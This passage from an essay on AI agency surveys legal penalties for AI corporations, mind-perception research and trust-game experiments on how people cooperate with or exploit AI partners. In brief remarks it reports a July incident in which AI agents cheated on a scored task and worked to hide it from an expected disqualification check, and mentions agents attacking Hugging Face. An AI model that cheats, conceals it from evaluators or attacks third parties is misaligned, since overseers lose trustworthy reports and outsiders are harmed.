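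Another objection is that a penalty might change an AI system's behaviour without being bad for the system. Arbel and colleagues accept this. Their plan requires agents only to recognise that they need resources to achieve their goals, not to want anything or fear a fine. An A-corp's money could still compensate its victims. But someone who believes wrongdoers should suffer would have no reason to think that anyone in the A-corp had suffered, except perhaps its human owners.

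A fine is therefore an assigned stake, but it has effects outside any game. If an A-corp can't pay for computing power, its agents stop running, as would the program that sold translations if it didn't earn its running costs. The same doubts apply to both, since other people would still maintain the machines and copies might be running elsewhere.

There is little evidence so far about how well such penalties would work. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation to show that language models change their choices when the legal consequences change. Because the penalties are simulated, it can show that the models' strategies respond to assigned stakes, but not that a real fine would matter to them.

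The July incident illustrates a different problem. The agents expected the scorer to disqualify anyone who had cheated, and this shaped their behavior for days, although the check apparently did not exist. They kept cheating but worked to hide it, as a person who fears a fine may do.

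## Surveys and behavioural studies: how people treat machines as agents

Dennett holds that a system is an agent when people can usefully interpret it as one. On this view, how people interpret machines matters, but majority opinion can't settle whether a machine is an agent. Most people could treat a system as an agent and predict its behaviour badly, or refuse to treat it as one when doing so would help them predict it.

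People readily see agents. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a door-like opening. Almost all the students described it as a story about characters with motives. The movements were fixed in advance, so the shapes could not have responded to any change in the stakes. But a story about a bully and two victims is easier to remember than a list of positions, which helps explain why viewers saw a story.

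### Two dimensions of mind

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked people to compare the minds of 13 characters. These included a fetus, a baby, several adults, a dead woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, God, a sociable robot and the respondent (Harvard Gazette, *What does it mean to have a mind?*, 2007). The survey covered 18 capacities, such as feeling pain. Respondents saw photos and short descriptions of the characters, and judged which of two had more of a given capacity.

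Gray and her co-authors then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. It reduced the 18 capacities to two dimensions.

| Dimension | Capacities | Share of the variation in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment, joy | 88% |
| Agency | Self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication, thought | 8% |

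Theriault and Young (2014) compare the agency dimension to what the intentional stance identifies. Their example is a robot, which people may think capable of complex goals but less capable of pain or fear. People tend to see a baby the other way round.

Desire belongs to the experience dimension, along with hunger and pain. On the standard view of action, an agent needs desires as well as beliefs, so "agency" in this survey means something narrower, roughly the ability to plan and control oneself. In game terms, it resembles skill at following a strategy, while experience resembles having something to lose. The comparison is loose because the survey had no question about where a character's goals came from.

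Bower reports in *Two dimensions of mind perception* that respondents thought characters with a lot of agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, but wanted most to avoid harming those with a high capacity for experience, such as a young girl. This is roughly the distinction between moral agents and moral patients. The finding suggests that people might expect a planning machine to behave well without feeling that they need to treat it well.

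### Playing against a machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this with money. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, giving each player 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two US cents.

Some participants played with another person and others with an AI agent, which the instructions described as developed to reason like a human. Everyone played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect. The researchers also used three games in which both players choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate can gain by defecting. In Stag Hunt, defecting would earn that player 50 points instead of 100.

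| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in what people expected was statistically significant. People did not distrust the machine, but they exploited it more often than they exploited a person when they could gain by it. In Stag Hunt, defecting against a cooperating machine would have put them ahead of it but earned them fewer points than cooperating, and they cooperated with it about as often as with a person. A wish to beat machines therefore can't explain the other results.

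In another game, the partner could not gain by cooperating but took a risk to give the participant a better result, which made its kindness unmistakable. When the partner was human, 43% of participants returned the favour, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

These players seem to have treated the machine as a strategist, whether or not they thought it had stakes of its own. In the Trust game, the first player does better on average by leaving the decision to the partner if the partner's chance of sharing is above about 43% (30/70). Participants were as willing to do this with the AI as with a person, which makes sense if they expected it to share about as often.

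The evidence about stakes is less clear. Perhaps the participants thought that nobody lost anything when the machine lost points. But Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people who cooperate each give up some personal interest for a mutual benefit. If a machine just pursues the objective it was given, it sacrifices nothing by cooperating, so there is nothing to reciprocate. The participants would then be responding to the machine's inability to choose its own objectives, whether or not anyone bore its losses.

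### Who receives the machine's winnings

These explanations make different predictions when a person receives the machine's points, because the loss then matters to someone but the machine is no more able to choose its objectives. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed 160 earlier experiments and found that participants in 132 of them were never told what happened to the machine's earnings. They then compared how people treat a machine when its points go to a person and when they do not.

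The study had 1,198 participants, most of whom made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. In one of the two games, the partner had no moves, so it was not a player by the first condition of the game-theoretic definition, and participants could respond only to what it stood to gain.

| Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| The partner, a fellow human | 29.9% |
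| An uninvolved person, with a machine as partner | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| The machine | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |
| Participants were not told | 14.5% |

Generosity to machines fell by almost half or more when no human received the money. Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated that people who were already ahead would pay about 53p to raise a human partner's earnings by £1, about 31p if the partner was a machine that earned money for a person, and almost nothing if it was a machine that did not.

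So the stakes explain much of how people treat machines, but the stakes that influenced people were those of the human the machine was playing for. People still gave less to a machine playing for someone else than to a human partner, which leaves some room for the explanation based on sacrifice.

People also distinguish wanting something from behaving as if one wants it, which is close to the distinction between own and assigned stakes. Von Schenk and colleagues describe a study in which 299 people rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100. Average agreement was 26 for the claim that machines need or desire money, 65 for the claim that machines can behave as if they desire it when someone programs them to, and 83 for the claim that humans need or desire it.

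But self-interest can distort these judgments. Among players who were not told where the machine's money went, 42% believed that nobody received it, a convenient belief for those who had kept the money. Von Schenk and colleagues showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, and only 18% believed this.

### The same machine in Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. As second players in the Trust game, 56% of the Japanese participants shared with the AI and 66% with a human, compared with 34% and 75% of the Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated almost as often with the AI as with a human.

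Japanese participants who exploited the AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The Japanese participants may have been more inclined to think that robots have feelings, more concerned about their reputation, or more likely to imagine a person who would benefit from the machine's success. The study did not test these explanations. It found that people in Japan exploit machines less than Americans do, but it was too small to show that they don't exploit them at all.

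The AI agent was much simpler than its description suggested. It cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the proportion of people who had cooperated in the same position. If the researchers had changed the payoffs, this probability would have stayed the same until they collected new choices from people. The agent followed a strategy in the most permissive sense, but only the people it copied had responded to the stakes.

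Participants could still predict the machine fairly well by treating it as a person. In Japan, 70% of second players expected it to trust them, and it did so with a probability of 68%. The intentional stance can therefore work on a machine that imitates people, even if the machine doesn't weigh its options. The machine was equally simple in both countries, so the difference in how people treated it can't show that it had more at stake in one of them.

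These experiments also provide little evidence about how people treat the AI agents of 2026. The Japanese data come from 2021, and a partner that makes one random choice is very different from an agent that can write to people and work for days.

### Free will, consciousness and blame

Surveys measure people's beliefs about machines more directly. Astobiza (2023), in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, studied public beliefs about both. List interprets the results as a broadly negative answer on free will. By contrast, two thirds of respondents in a survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness, as reported in University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024).

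These results are compatible if, as List holds, consciousness and choice can exist separately. "Some degree" is also a low standard, since someone who thought ChatGPT was very slightly conscious would count. But the result makes it less clear that people see machines as planners that feel nothing. The robot in the 2007 survey appeared in a photo and a description, whereas ChatGPT can hold a conversation about feelings.

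Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), cite experimental research by Stuart and Kneer (2021) suggesting that when a robot's action causes harm, people are more likely to look for another human to hold accountable. Someone could do this and still treat the robot as an agent, just as people can hold a company accountable for what an employee did.

### Agency as a social relation

Some social scientists think that studies of attribution are about agency itself, and not just about people's opinions of it. Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a relation between an entity and those who deal with it. Their argument is roughly this:

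1. Being an agent involves being accountable to others.
2. Accountability depends on how others respond, so it can't lie wholly within an individual.
3. So agency is not a property of an AI model, and it makes no sense to say that a model has more of it than its predecessor.

They take their account of accountability from Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame, having a right to do certain things, and having a duty to do others.

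Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig and of Franklin and Graesser. All six included control and the design of behaviour. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any part of accountability, because he expected an agent that benefited from another's action to return the favour.

Some of the evidence that agency is something people ascribe comes from language. Samoan and some other languages can mark the subject of "the boy threw the rock" differently from the subject of "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists clues about whom speakers see as agents. Speakers of the same language can also disagree about what counts as an agent. Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment with ChatGPT in which some participants afterwards described it as an agent and others did not.

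They also have a practical worry that a company that persuades the public its model is an agent may be able to shift blame onto the model. They suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, accept its explanation as a real answer for what it did, or exchange gifts with it. A gift usually creates an expectation of something in return, and they think it would sound absurd to expect this of present systems.

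The argument does not fully support its conclusion. Even if accountability depends on other people, flexibility is a capacity that researchers can test. If a model anticipates reactions better than its predecessor, it has more of the flexibility that agency requires, whatever anyone thinks of it. People can also be wrong about accountability. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, but the trials did not make the pigs able to answer for what they had done.

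Timaite and Castelle also criticise experiments on deception by AI models. They argue that when researchers instruct a model to achieve something at all costs and then find that it deceives people, they have already treated it as an agent. The criticism is fair for such prompts, but nobody instructed the agents of July 2026 to attack Hugging Face.

### Relations as games

A functionalist can reply that social relations are games. On this view, a duty is a move that others penalise a player for omitting, a right is a move they allow, and praise and blame are moves they make in response. Being accountable means holding a position in a game whose other players respond in these ways, just as being White means holding a position in chess.

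The Trust game shows how this works. The second player gains 30 points by taking everything instead of sharing. Suppose that a player who does so has a probability q of paying a fine of f points. Sharing is then the better choice if

70 > 100 − qf, or qf > 30.

So a fine of 60 is enough if the chance of having to pay it is above one half. The calculation is the same whether the second player is a person or a machine, and whether a person or a machine imposes the fine. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, by Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), suggests that such incentives also reduce people's bias against partners they assume to be machines.

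A defender of the relational view can answer that fines don't explain why people feel obliged. In the original Trust game, three quarters of second players shared with another person although nobody could punish them. The functionalist can include guilt in the payoffs. If someone's guilt about taking everything would outweigh 30 points, that person does better to share. This would also explain why Americans, who reported little guilt about exploiting the AI, shared with it less often.

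Adding a penalty for guilt to people's payoffs after seeing how they behave could explain any behaviour. The guilt ratings make the explanation less arbitrary because they are separate evidence, although they show only a correlation and participants gave them after the game. Designers could also give a machine a penalty for exploiting its partner. The machine would then share for the same formal reason as people do, but the penalty would be an assigned stake.

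The functionalist also has to accept that someone or something sets a game's rules. Timaite and Castelle mention driverless cars, for which California has both granted and withdrawn permission to operate. Withdrawing permission changes what a car may do and how others may respond to it, even though the car can steer and avoid pedestrians as well as before. A relationalist would call this a change in the car's agency, and a functionalist would call it a change in the game.
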